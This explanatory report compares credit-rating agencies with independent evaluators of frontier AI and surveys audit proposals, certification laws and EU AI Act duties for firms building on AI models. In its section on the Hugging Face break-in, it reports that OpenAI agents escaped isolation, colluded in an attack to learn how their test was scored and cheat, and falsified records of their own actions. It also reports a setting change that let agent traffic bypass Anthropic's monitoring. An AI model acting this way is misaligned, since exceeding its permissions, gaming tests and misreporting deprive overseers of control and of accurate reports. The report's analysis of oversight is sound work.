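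A private letter rating could serve the second purpose. An agency gives it to the borrower and certain investors but does not publish it. The insurer passes it to the NAIC, which converts it the same way as a public rating. Investors say they use private ratings to protect sensitive information, but keeping a rating private also removes outside scrutiny. Drexler and Polacek (2026) point out in *Market Knows Best* that the investor pays for these ratings and, in this case, has a reason to want a high one.

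Life insurers' privately rated holdings grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025. Small agencies accounted for most of the growth in private ratings. Institutional Investor cites International Monetary Fund figures showing that the three largest agencies rated about 1,000 private securities in both 2019 and 2023, while the number rated by specialist firms rose from about 2,000 to about 7,000.

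In 2024, NAIC analysts reported on 109 securities that had moved in 2023 from a grade set by the Securities Valuation Office to one based on a private rating. About 97% of them received a better grade, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024). The average gain was 2.74 notches, where a notch is one step on the scale, such as from BBB to BBB+. The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* gives averages of 3.01 notches for small agencies and 1.9 for large ones. A three-notch gain takes a security from BB, a speculative grade, to BBB. Seventeen of the securities moved from speculative to investment grade.

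These averages probably overstate how generous private ratings usually are. An insurer had little reason to move a security if the private grade was no better, and the 109 securities were only about 1.3% of the 8,152 with private ratings in 2023. The study is better evidence of what insurers could gain by choosing between two judgements.

The NAIC later withdrew the study. In a notice dated 15 May 2025, it explained that the report needed "further editorial work to clarify the analysis presented" and that readers could misconstrue or misuse its information, but it did not identify any error in the figures (NAIC, 2025). The DESK dates the withdrawal to August 2024, which conflicts with the notice. Gschossmann and colleagues, writing a year after the notice, also date the withdrawal to May 2025 and add that it came amid a dispute among rating agencies. Because the study was withdrawn, the 2.74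 figure is best treated as provisional.

KBRA, an agency active in private ratings, criticised its larger rival Fitch for relying on the withdrawn report and suggested that Fitch was trying to win market share. Fitch replied that studies published in 2022 had reached similar conclusions, and that it would update its analysis if the NAIC provided new information. Both companies have a commercial interest in the outcome of this dispute.

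### The 2026 studies and KBRA's reply

Gschossmann and colleagues compared bonds that the same company had issued in the same quarter and found that the capital charge was about 1.9 percentage points lower on a privately rated bond than on a comparable publicly rated one. Privately rated bonds are more often secured on the borrower's assets, which could justify a better grade. The researchers adjusted for this and other differences, though they may have missed some. They found that the insurers hit hardest by the 2021 reform shifted most toward private ratings. Correcting for generous grades removed about half of the reform's apparent reduction in portfolio risk.

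Privately rated bonds also paid almost a percentage point more interest than public ones with the same rating, similar to the usual difference between BBB and BB bonds. The extra interest could reflect hidden default risk, but private bonds are also harder to sell, so investors would demand more interest even if the ratings were accurate. Drexler and Polacek, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, separated the two explanations by looking at defaults between 2020 and 2025 and at how much trading moved each bond's price. They found that illiquidity explained a substantial part of the extra interest. The difference in defaults equaled about one rating notch overall and three among investment-grade bonds.

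A third study, by Li, Oh and Ricciardi at Columbia Business School, compared impairments, the losses an insurer records when it no longer expects to recover a bond's full cost. Privately rated bonds were about twice as likely to be impaired as public bonds with the same grade, though the rate was below 1%, according to The Royal Gazette. The researchers estimated that private grades were two to three notches too high, and that correcting them would require up to $4.5 billion more capital, Institutional Investor reports.

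Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026) replied for KBRA. They object that an impairment is an accounting entry, not a default, and that the study counts small and large impairments alike. They also object that it applies a two-notch correction to every private rating, although its strongest evidence comes from speculative-grade bonds, which make up only about a tenth of the total. Three months later, Drexler and Polacek published results that weaken part of this reply. They used defaults and found a larger gap among investment-grade bonds than among speculative-grade ones. Cox and colleagues' stronger objection is that the data do not show which agency rated each bond, so the study can't show whether a few lenient agencies caused the difference.

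An extra $4 billion is about 0.5% of US life insurers' total capital, and would lower the industry's main capital ratio from 868% to 830%. On these estimates, a general shortage of capital is unlikely. But an industry average is a poor guide to individual insurers that hold many private ratings, and the impairments occurred in fairly calm years.

### Challenging a single rating

Since 2024, insurers have had to file the agency's written reasons for most private ratings. NAIC (2025) acknowledged in its August meeting papers that a "very large number" of private ratings lacked the required report at the end of 2024.

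In November 2024, regulators also gave themselves the power to challenge a rating. They planned to start using it in January 2026 but first had to build the necessary software. Officials reported that the process was working in August 2026, according to minutes in NAIC's *Invested Assets (E) Task Force* (2026).

*How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims* (Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne, 2026) describes how regulators can challenge a rating. A regulator or a member of the Securities Valuation Office's staff first identifies a rating that seems unreasonable. If the office's credit committee agrees, it asks the insurers that hold the security for information, and they have 45 days to provide it, or 90 with an extension. The office then makes its own assessment. It can seek to remove the rating only if the two grades differ by at least three notches. A panel of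 state regulators hears from the insurer, and from the rating agency if the insurer wishes, before it votes. If the panel removes the rating, the insurer can use another eligible agency's rating if one exists. Otherwise, the office's grade applies.

The procedure gives insurers a fair hearing, but it will miss a lot of moderate rating inflation. A security with the average gain in the withdrawn study, 2.74 notches, would fall just short of the threshold. A bias of one notch across thousands of bonds could never trigger a challenge. The NAIC received 8,229 private ratings in 2024, according to SFA's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025), and expects to use the new power only in the most egregious cases. An insurer can also protect itself by obtaining a second favourable rating in advance.

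### Assessing each agency

If an agency's ratings are systematically biased, regulators need to check the agency itself. At present, any agency registered with the SEC can apply to have its ratings count. The agencies supply the tables that match their grades to NAIC designations, and the NAIC has no formal process for checking whether one agency's BBB means the same as another's. Sonnichsen and colleagues, who work for the NAIC, write that regulators rely on the agencies "with no oversight".

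In May 2026 the NAIC published a proposed framework, developed with the accounting firm PwC, for assessing rating agencies. The NAIC would compare how often bonds with equivalent grades default, lose money or change grade. If the results suggested a problem, it would examine the agency's methods and regrade a sample of the securities the agency had rated, usually tolerating differences of less than three notches. Possible penalties include changing how an agency's grades convert into designations or refusing to accept them. Agencies already on the list would have provisional acceptance for 36 months while the NAIC assessed them.

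At a meeting on 12 August, S&P warned that penalising agencies for disagreeing could encourage them to copy one another and so make the same mistakes. This is a serious objection, because an error about house prices spread widely before 2008. Fitch proposed comparing each agency's grades with its own record of defaults, as European and British bank supervisors do. That would leave agencies free to disagree, but a new agency or type of bond may have little record to examine. KBRA asked the NAIC not to treat a short record as a fault in itself.

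Moody's argued that a three-notch tolerance was too wide and would allow rating shopping. It also warned that evidence from public ratings might not apply to private ones, which are often concentrated in industries with few public ratings. The insurers' trade body supported the framework but wanted it introduced openly and without disrupting markets. Private placement investors asked for notice before any penalty that would change insurers' capital requirements.

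The Pinpoint Policy Institute objected on legal grounds, because federal law bars the SEC and the states from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. Jake Garn, the Utah regulator who chaired the meeting, replied that the NAIC would not tell agencies how to rate bonds and was only becoming a better-informed user of ratings. That distinction is reasonable in principle, though an agency that depends on insurers' business may find it hard to ignore the NAIC's view of its methods.

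The working group sent the framework back for revision, and the wider dispute continued into the autumn. In September, *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported new checks on ratings, valuations and offshore reinsurance. In October, life insurers opposed a proposed change to capital rules for asset-backed securities (St. Clair, 2026, *NAIC proposal hints at wider scrutiny of insurer investments*).

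### Why regulators returned to ratings for company loans

In 2023 the NAIC decided to stop using ratings for collateralised loan obligations (CLOs), which are pools of company loans sold in slices, and to model them itself. It postponed the change several times while the American Academy of Actuaries studied the model and the capital charges. The Academy recommended keeping the ratings but changing the charges. In August 2026, after several NAIC committees had accepted this advice, the NAIC published a draft rule that would restore automatic conversion of CLO ratings. Comments closed on 14 September.

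The actuaries proposed an additional capital charge for some CLO slices rated BBB− or lower if the slice makes up 4% or less of the pool. Once losses reach such a thin slice, they can quickly wipe it out. Regulators would still use the agency's rating but require more capital where they thought the rating alone was a poor guide.

In 2026 the NAIC also found out how much it depended on the agencies. After an intruder stole some of the agencies' data from the NAIC's systems in June, several agencies cut off their ratings feeds. On 18 June the NAIC stopped assigning designations based on ratings, and the feeds did not return until August. The NAIC had the authority to disagree with the agencies, but it could not quickly replace them. A firm that relies on an outside evaluator to check its claims assistant could be in the same position, unless its own staff can run at least the most important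 tests.

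## Outside evaluators of AI models and who pays them

The insurer cannot test for every danger itself, so it may want test results from someone other than the developer. Several organisations test the most capable ("frontier") models. How far to trust them depends partly on who chooses the reviewer, who pays and who controls the report, as it did with credit ratings and Gujarat's pollution audits. Access matters more here than in those cases, because nobody can examine an unreleased model or a developer's internal systems unless the developer agrees.

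### Who tests frontier models, and on what terms

The British government funds the AI Security Institute, which since November 2023 has built what it calls "one of the largest safety evaluation teams globally". Its mission is to inform governments, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, so advising private customers is not its main job. The institute doesn't need developers' money, but it needs their cooperation to test a model before release, and developers sometimes give it little time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the institute and another evaluator, Apollo Research, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model since superseded.

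METR, a non-profit, says it takes no funding from frontier developers. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment, in which outsiders get access similar to an employee's. The staff member found that changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that the monitoring skipped it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. But this was a one-off visit, and it covered only part of the monitoring.

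Commercial firms test AI systems for paying clients, who normally choose the firm and decide who sees the report. A deployer that hires such a firm avoids the issuer-pays problem, but the firm can examine only what the deployer can access. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) quotes Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, who complains that many evaluations measure only performance and ignore how much a model's answers vary with the prompt. Syphard's firm sells evaluations, but the complaint is fair. An insurer, for example, would want to know whether rewording a claim changes the model's recommendation.

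Evaluation agreements differ in who controls publication. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the public rarely sees the contracts, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses confidential information. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, four developers supplied confidential information and let METR publish without their approval, though METR removed some supporting context without marking every omission. Other agreements could include an exit clause, which lets the developer block publication of the findings and disclose only that a review took place. Charnock, Williams and colleagues think such clauses might persuade more developers to take part. The clauses would also make favourable reviews more likely to be published than unfavourable ones, as rating shopping did.

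### What METR could establish about the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then invited two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, to study the agents' behaviour. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it, and they spent six days there in total.

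METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and that roughly 700 joined an attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. Nobody outside OpenAI could have worked out the agents' motive by sending questions to the public service.

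Two of the findings matter to deployers. About 5% of the agents involved were running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public, although OpenAI had switched off its filters against hacking for the test. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions, though only in small trials. An insurer should therefore check what its assistant did against its own payment and claims systems rather than rely on the assistant's account.

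OpenAI set the dates and questions for the investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Redwood researcher Greenblatt's own summary (2026), lists three questions that were out of scope: whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were any good. A customer deciding whether to stay with OpenAI would probably care most about these questions. The investigators also could not question the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI redacted some details of the model's training. The records had a gap of about ten days, and the investigators relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing nothing critical.

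They had far more material than three people could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. METR saw no specific case of the model lying but could not rule this out.

METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. Its dependence on access is more worrying. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report says so. In a footnote, METR adds that it needs good relationships with companies and knew its report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in future. It says these considerations "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction,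 but it stands by its conclusions.

METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but the pressure resembles that on a rating agency that fears losing a client. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that METR's future access depended entirely on OpenAI's goodwill. Critics have also pointed to personal ties. Curi reports that one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation had ended. AI companies reply that the field is small and that people who have worked at a developer are well qualified to evaluate models.

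Gujarat's reformed auditors were also paid, but the factories could not choose or dismiss them, and their reports became more truthful. So a deployer reading an outside evaluation should ask whether the developer paid the evaluator, and also whether it could refuse to invite the evaluator back.

Since the break-in, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host embedded evaluators. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has offered ongoing access, with desks, laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk teams. Under his proposal, the company could redact sensitive material but not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend fixing access rights in advance and publishing detailed reports at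 least quarterly. Fixed rights would make evaluators less dependent on being invited back, but a company could still withdraw rights it had granted voluntarily.

### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

An evaluation protects customers only if somebody acts on it. In November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues published the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, the first large count of how companies responded to evaluations. They collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

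For 154 of the 179 (86%), Casper and colleagues found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. They found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

The 86% figure may include problems that companies fixed, because a response counted only if it was a specific measure, such as a changed model or a new safeguard, that the company publicly attributed to the finding. A developer that fixed a fault quietly or without crediting the evaluator would count as not responding. Companies do sometimes fix problems after private reports. Anthropic, for example, acted quickly on some of METR's serious findings in March. Classifying the risks and responses also required judgement, and Casper has co-authored several papers that call for stronger outside scrutiny, including both papers by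 Charnock and colleagues.

For a deployer, though, an undocumented fix is hardly better than none. If the insurer reads that outside testers got the model it uses to reveal one customer's data to another, it needs to know whether its version still does so. Judging by these figures, it will seldom find the answer in public sources, so it should ask the developer and repeat the test if it can.

### Levels of access and levels of assurance

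The phrase "independently evaluated" can mean that an evaluator spent an afternoon questioning a chatbot or months inside a company. Two proposals from January 2026 offer ways to distinguish such evaluations.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues look at what the evaluator could see. They separate access to the model, information about it and time, and define three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
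|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests and read answers ("black-box") | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Also see some internals, such as log probabilities ("grey-box") | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | Full access, including internal calculations and fine-tuning ("white-box") | Comprehensive | A step-change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

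They match these levels to three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Deeper access mainly reduces the number of dangerous abilities that a test misses. If white-box testing caught 80% of serious faults, as in the earlier example, a model that passed would have a 2.2% chance of being faulty, compared with about 6.3% if black-box testing caught only 40%. These rates are invented, but they show why a report should state its level of access next to its result. Deeper access also creates security risks. Log probabilities, for example, can help an outsider infer a model's size and design. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think safeguards from other industries can probably contain such risks.

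Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much an audit's conclusion depends on the company's word. At AAL-1, the lowest level and the best of current practice, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the company. At AAL-4, auditing is continuous and can rule out significant deception by the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 soon for the leading developers.

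Their audits would cover the whole company because a model's risks also depend on the hardware it runs on and on how the company makes decisions. A model can do harm without going on sale, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. The audits would address misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction. Auditors would state the assumptions behind their findings, which would lapse if an assumption stopped being true. That would help a deployer whose provider changes the model it serves, but only if someone tells the deployer.

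To protect independence, auditors would disclose their financial ties, and people would have to wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors but do not settle on one.

The lead author, Miles Brundage, runs AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes such audits. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) lists AVERI's funders, including foundations, the AI Underwriting Company, and current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers. Brundage told Fortune that large companies buying AI models might demand audits. A group of large customers might be able to force an audit of OpenAI, which one mid-sized insurer could hardly do alone.

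### Rival designs

Several American proposals would have governments license private verifiers, often called independent verification organisations, and let developers choose among them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the largest developers to hire one. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* puts the threshold for very large firms at $5 billion in revenue and says the verifiers would face conflict-of-interest rules.

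AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this approach, answers that verifiers would compete to improve their methods and that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work failed in practice. Revocation might work for common faults that show up quickly, but it would be a weak threat where the concern is a rare catastrophe, since a careless verifier could collect fees for years before anything exposed it. The evidence from bond ratings also gives little reason to expect competition for developers' fees to raise standards. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom concedes that a competitive market suits voluntary verification better than the mandatory kind it wants for catastrophic risks.

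Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that a common fund, rather than the developers, select and pay the assessors. This is close to the Gujarat reform, which also relied on re-checks.

A proposal in AI Frontiers would instead make developers buy liability insurance. Insurers would have a reason to check how dangerous a model is, because they would lose their own money if they underestimated the danger. The main difficulty is that insurers lack information. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* observes that they cannot see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist, and so cannot price the risk. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. Compulsory cover could plausibly solve this problem for ordinary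 losses, since insurers could refuse to cover a developer until it let them inspect its systems. But if a policy pays at most $1 billion and an accident does $100 billion of damage, the insurer bears 1% of the loss and has little reason to care about the rest.

In September 2026 the White House favoured leaving the industry to police itself, according to Curi. This could be done through a standards body run by the developers. They already have a joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, whose *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how its members use outside assessors "where appropriate". Henry Papadatos, who directs the non-profit SaferAI, objects that voluntary measures rest only on the companies' goodwill. The case for self-regulation is that the companies know the technology best and that Congress is unlikely to act soon. But the companies would first have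 to agree, and a White House official told Curi that they "haven't agreed on anything". A shared standard would still help deployers compare models, even if the developers left out tests that their own models might fail.

Governments could also do the testing themselves. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone would have the expertise, capacity and agility, but the UK institute's large team suggests that at least some can hire the necessary people. Secrecy may be a bigger problem for deployers. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, complains that almost nobody knows what is in the US government's framework for testing frontier models, although a freedom of information request had produced 132 pages of records. Governments have good reason to hide the details of some security tests, but deployers can't use results they never see or judge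 results without knowing the criteria.

### Certificates with legal effect

Partnoy's regulatory licence arose when a good rating began to bring legal benefits whether or not it was accurate. Some AI proposals would do something similar for safety certificates:

| Measure | Role of the outside verifier | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut's AI law | Its certificate helps a company in court without fully shielding it | Enacted in spring 2026, as a pilot with up to five verifiers |
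| California's SB 813 | Meeting its standards would have given protection from tort liability (claims for harm) | Failed |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | The largest developers must hire one | In committee |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large developers must hire one each year to audit compliance | Cited as a legal requirement by Charnock, Williams and colleagues |

The Connecticut and California entries follow AI Frontiers' account, which adds that Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the FRONTIER Act was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to two House committees the same day, with no further action listed as of September. The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), so it could miss the smaller, cheaper models that many businesses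 buy.

A duty to hire a verifier creates demand for verification, much as the bank rules of the 1930s created demand for credit ratings. Giving certified developers protection in court also rewards a favourable result. Suppose a developer expects to pay $50 million a year in damages and a certificate would halve that. The certificate is then worth $25 million a year, even if customers know that it means little. If the developer would have a 60% chance of getting it from a strict verifier and a 95% chance from a lenient one, choosing the lenient one saves it an average of $8.75 million a year. It could pay the lenient verifier almost that much extra and still save money.

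Certification can have a weaker legal effect than an AAA rating. Under Fathom's proposal, as Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers* summarises it, courts would presume that a certified company met a heightened standard of care. The person suing could try to rebut that presumption, for example by showing that the verifier never tested the fault that caused the harm. By contrast, investors' doubts about an AAA rating did not raise a bank's capital requirement. Still, companies would have the greatest advantage against injured people, few of whom could afford to challenge a technical audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

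This protection could also harm a deployer. If the claims assistant wrongly refuses hundreds of claims and the insurer sues the developer, the developer might cite the certificate in its defence, even though the insurer might have chosen the model partly because of it. Before relying on a certificate, the insurer should ask what the verifier tested, on which version and under what conditions, and whether the certificate would limit what the insurer could recover.

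A firm that builds on a model should also ask for results about its own use. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that when an evaluation draws on information from both developer and deployer, the deployer should learn how the model performs in its own setting without receiving the developer's trade secrets. The paper also proposes that every evaluation produce a public statement of its boundaries, result and limitations. For an insurer, a report that the model misread 4% of flood exclusions in the insurer's own claims would be far more useful than a certificate that the developer manages catastrophic risk adequately.

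## What European law and contracts give a deployer

An insurer that sells policies in the EU can ask a developer how often its model misreads flood exclusions, but the developer can decline to answer unless a law or contract requires it to. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires developers to give some information to firms that build on their models.

### Who counts as a provider

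Under the Act, Anthropic and OpenAI are providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks. A firm that builds on these models is the provider of an AI system if it develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 25*). A deployer, in the Act's narrow sense, is a firm that uses an AI system under its own authority (Springlex, *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*). If the insurer builds a claims assistant on Claude and uses it under its own name, it is both provider and deployer. If it buys a finished product from a company such as CLARA Analytics, it is only a deployer.

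A system provider's duties depend mostly on whether the system is "high-risk". The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, along with risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. It does not list ordinary claims handling, so the claims assistant probably isn't subject to the strictest rules. The insurer would face those rules if its personnel department used the same model to rank job applicants.

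A firm can also become the provider of a high-risk system without building anything. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the official text as amended in July 2026, this happens if the firm puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A firm could easily do the last by accident. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, reads the Act as probably covering a firm that uses a general assistant for a high-risk task. An insurer that bought an office assistant to draft letters, and then let managers use it to shortlist job applicants, could be responsible for documentation it has never seen.

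The system's original supplier must then help. Under the 2026 amendments, this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, where relevant. But the supplier owes none of it if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This exclusion may be a single sentence in the terms of use, so the insurer should look for it before anyone shortlists an applicant.

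Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the regulation that amended the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products, according to the trade body Leaseurope. The Omnibus did not generally postpone the transparency duties in Article 50, which have applied since 2 August 2026, the law firm Cobalt notes. For example, a claims chatbot generally has to make clear to claimants that they are dealing with AI.

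### What a developer must hand over

Developers' duties under Article 53 have applied since August 2025. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires a developer to make documentation available to any firm that intends to build its model into an AI system. The insurer can therefore ask before it signs a contract, and it can ask even though claims handling is not on the high-risk list. The documentation must give the firm a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable it to meet its own duties under the Act. The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets the minimum contents. Authorities can request much more:

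| Information | Firms building on the model | Authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks and acceptable-use policy | Yes | On request |
| Architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats | Yes | On request |
| Type and source of training and testing data | Yes, where applicable | On request |
| Results of evaluations | Not in the minimum | On request |
| Training methods and reasons for design choices | Not in the minimum | On request |
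| Computing power and energy used in training | Not in the minimum | On request |

The Act gives the insurer a right to the model's acceptable-use policy, which is already on the developer's website, but no express right to the test results. Developers publish many results in their system cards, so the lack of an express right matters for the results they leave out, such as how the model performed in Polish or which tests it failed before release.

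The insurer can argue that it should get more information than Annex XII lists, because the annex is only a minimum and a firm can hardly understand a model's limitations without knowing how it did in tests. The developer can reply that Article 53 also protects its trade secrets and confidential business information. The text does not settle which argument should prevail for a particular test.

A firm that buys a finished claims product is not entitled to documentation from the model's developer under this part of Article 53 and must ask its vendor instead. Developers that release a model's weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from these documentation duties, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

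The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models adds a standard form for the documentation. Signing the code is voluntary, and developers may use it to show that they comply with Article 53. The form covers the model's purpose, known limitations and integration requirements, but it mostly keeps the Act's division between what authorities see and what customers see. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the code leaves the main gaps open. The form does save customers from writing their own questionnaires.

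### Written agreements for high-risk systems

For high-risk systems, Article 25(4) of the Act requires the system provider and its suppliers to specify in a written contract what information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of things a supplier might supply, which makes it harder for a developer to argue that the duty doesn't cover models.

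The Act does not specify what the agreement must contain. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms, but Punzi and colleagues report that it had not yet done so. Schnurr suggests that a request should be valid only if the information is necessary for a specific duty, and that a customer should be able to ask for more about a component that strongly affects the system's risks. On this test, a firm whose recruitment system relies on a language model to score applicants could ask a lot about how the developer tested the model for bias, while a firm that uses the model only to correct spelling in job advertisements could ask for little.

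The problem is harder when the firm has no contract with the developer. Many firms buy access through a cloud company, and a recruitment product may use models from several developers. Schnurr proposes that each company get information from its direct supplier and pass it on. This is practical because a firm cannot negotiate with a developer it doesn't know about. But each company in the chain can lose or dilute the information, and Article 25(4) gives little detail on what companies further up the chain owe one another.

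Schnurr also proposes letting suppliers rule out high-risk use in their terms, though a supplier that knowingly accepted such use could not rely on the exclusion. Article 25(4) contains no such exemption. The paper's series received support or input from companies including Microsoft, which sells AI services and would benefit from narrower duties.

Trade secrets are another likely source of dispute. The clause of Article 25 that protects them refers only to the second and third paragraphs, not the fourth, which requires the written agreement. But a recital in the Act's explanatory preamble extends similar protection to suppliers, so a customer would be unwise to rely on the omission. Schnurr suggests that a supplier could show its most sensitive information to a trusted third party, which would check it and report to the customer. As with the confidential evaluations described earlier, the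 customer should ask who chooses and pays the checker.

It is unclear how strictly authorities will enforce the duty to cooperate. Article 25 itself sets no penalty, but before the Omnibus passed, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that negotiators had provisionally agreed to make breaches punishable.

### A recruitment system built on someone else's model

Punzi and colleagues worked with developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to find out what a firm would need to know in practice. They imagined a system that uses another company's language model to extract information from CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist for a human recruiter. They then turned the Act's requirements into a checklist of 94 items with 488 questions.

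They do not count how many of these questions a firm would be unable to answer. But comparing some of the questions with Annex XII shows where the developer's minimum information runs out, and how far a firm's own tests can make up for it:

| Question for the firm | What Annex XII provides | What the firm can do itself |
|---|---|---|
| Can you see the whole computation of a score? | Architecture and size, but not the calculation | Remove items from a CV and see how the score changes |
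| How does the model transform the data in a CV? | Formats of inputs and outputs | Compare the extracted data with the original CVs |
| Which groups is the system not trained to handle? | Type and source of training data | Compare scores for CVs that differ only in name or language |
| How do you stop changes to the developer's service from altering results? | Software versions, but no promise of advance notice | Fix the model version and rerun old cases |
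| Which faults at a supplier could cause errors? | Nothing specific about outages or faults | Monitor results and prepare a fallback |

The firm can learn a lot about how the system behaves but little about why. Suppose a test shows that applicants with an employment gap score 8% lower on average. The firm can correct the scores or tell recruiters to ignore the gap, but it still cannot tell whether the model learned the pattern from biased hiring data, or whether it also penalises something else the firm did not think to vary.

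This can become a legal problem when a rejected applicant asks for an explanation, which the Act will entitle some people to receive. The employer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The software vendor cannot give the employer that information if it could not obtain it.

Punzi and colleagues argue that access to the fuller documentation that authorities can request would help firms comply. It would help answer some questions, especially about testing, but it would not explain an individual score. Even a developer with all the weights often cannot say why its model preferred one CV to another, and Punzi and colleagues describe open models as opaque. For a use like recruitment, a firm may do better to use the language model only to extract facts from CVs, and to calculate the score with a simpler method that it can explain.

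The checklist has not yet been tested with real users, and it covers one imaginary system that uses the language model without further training. It is better evidence of what the law requires than of how many firms would fail to comply. A firm with a less sensitive product would have far fewer questions to answer.

### Whether a system card is part of the bargain

For an insurer whose claims assistant falls outside the high-risk rules, the contract with Anthropic matters more than Article 25. Anthropic provides its service "as is", which leaves open whether the insurer could still hold Anthropic to what its system card says.

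A published statement does not become a contractual promise just because a customer read it before signing. The contract may incorporate it, for example by guaranteeing that the service will match the supplier's documentation, though the parties could then dispute whether a system card counts as documentation. But many commercial contracts contain a clause making the written agreement the whole agreement. Together with an "as is" term, that clause makes it difficult to treat a system card as a promise.

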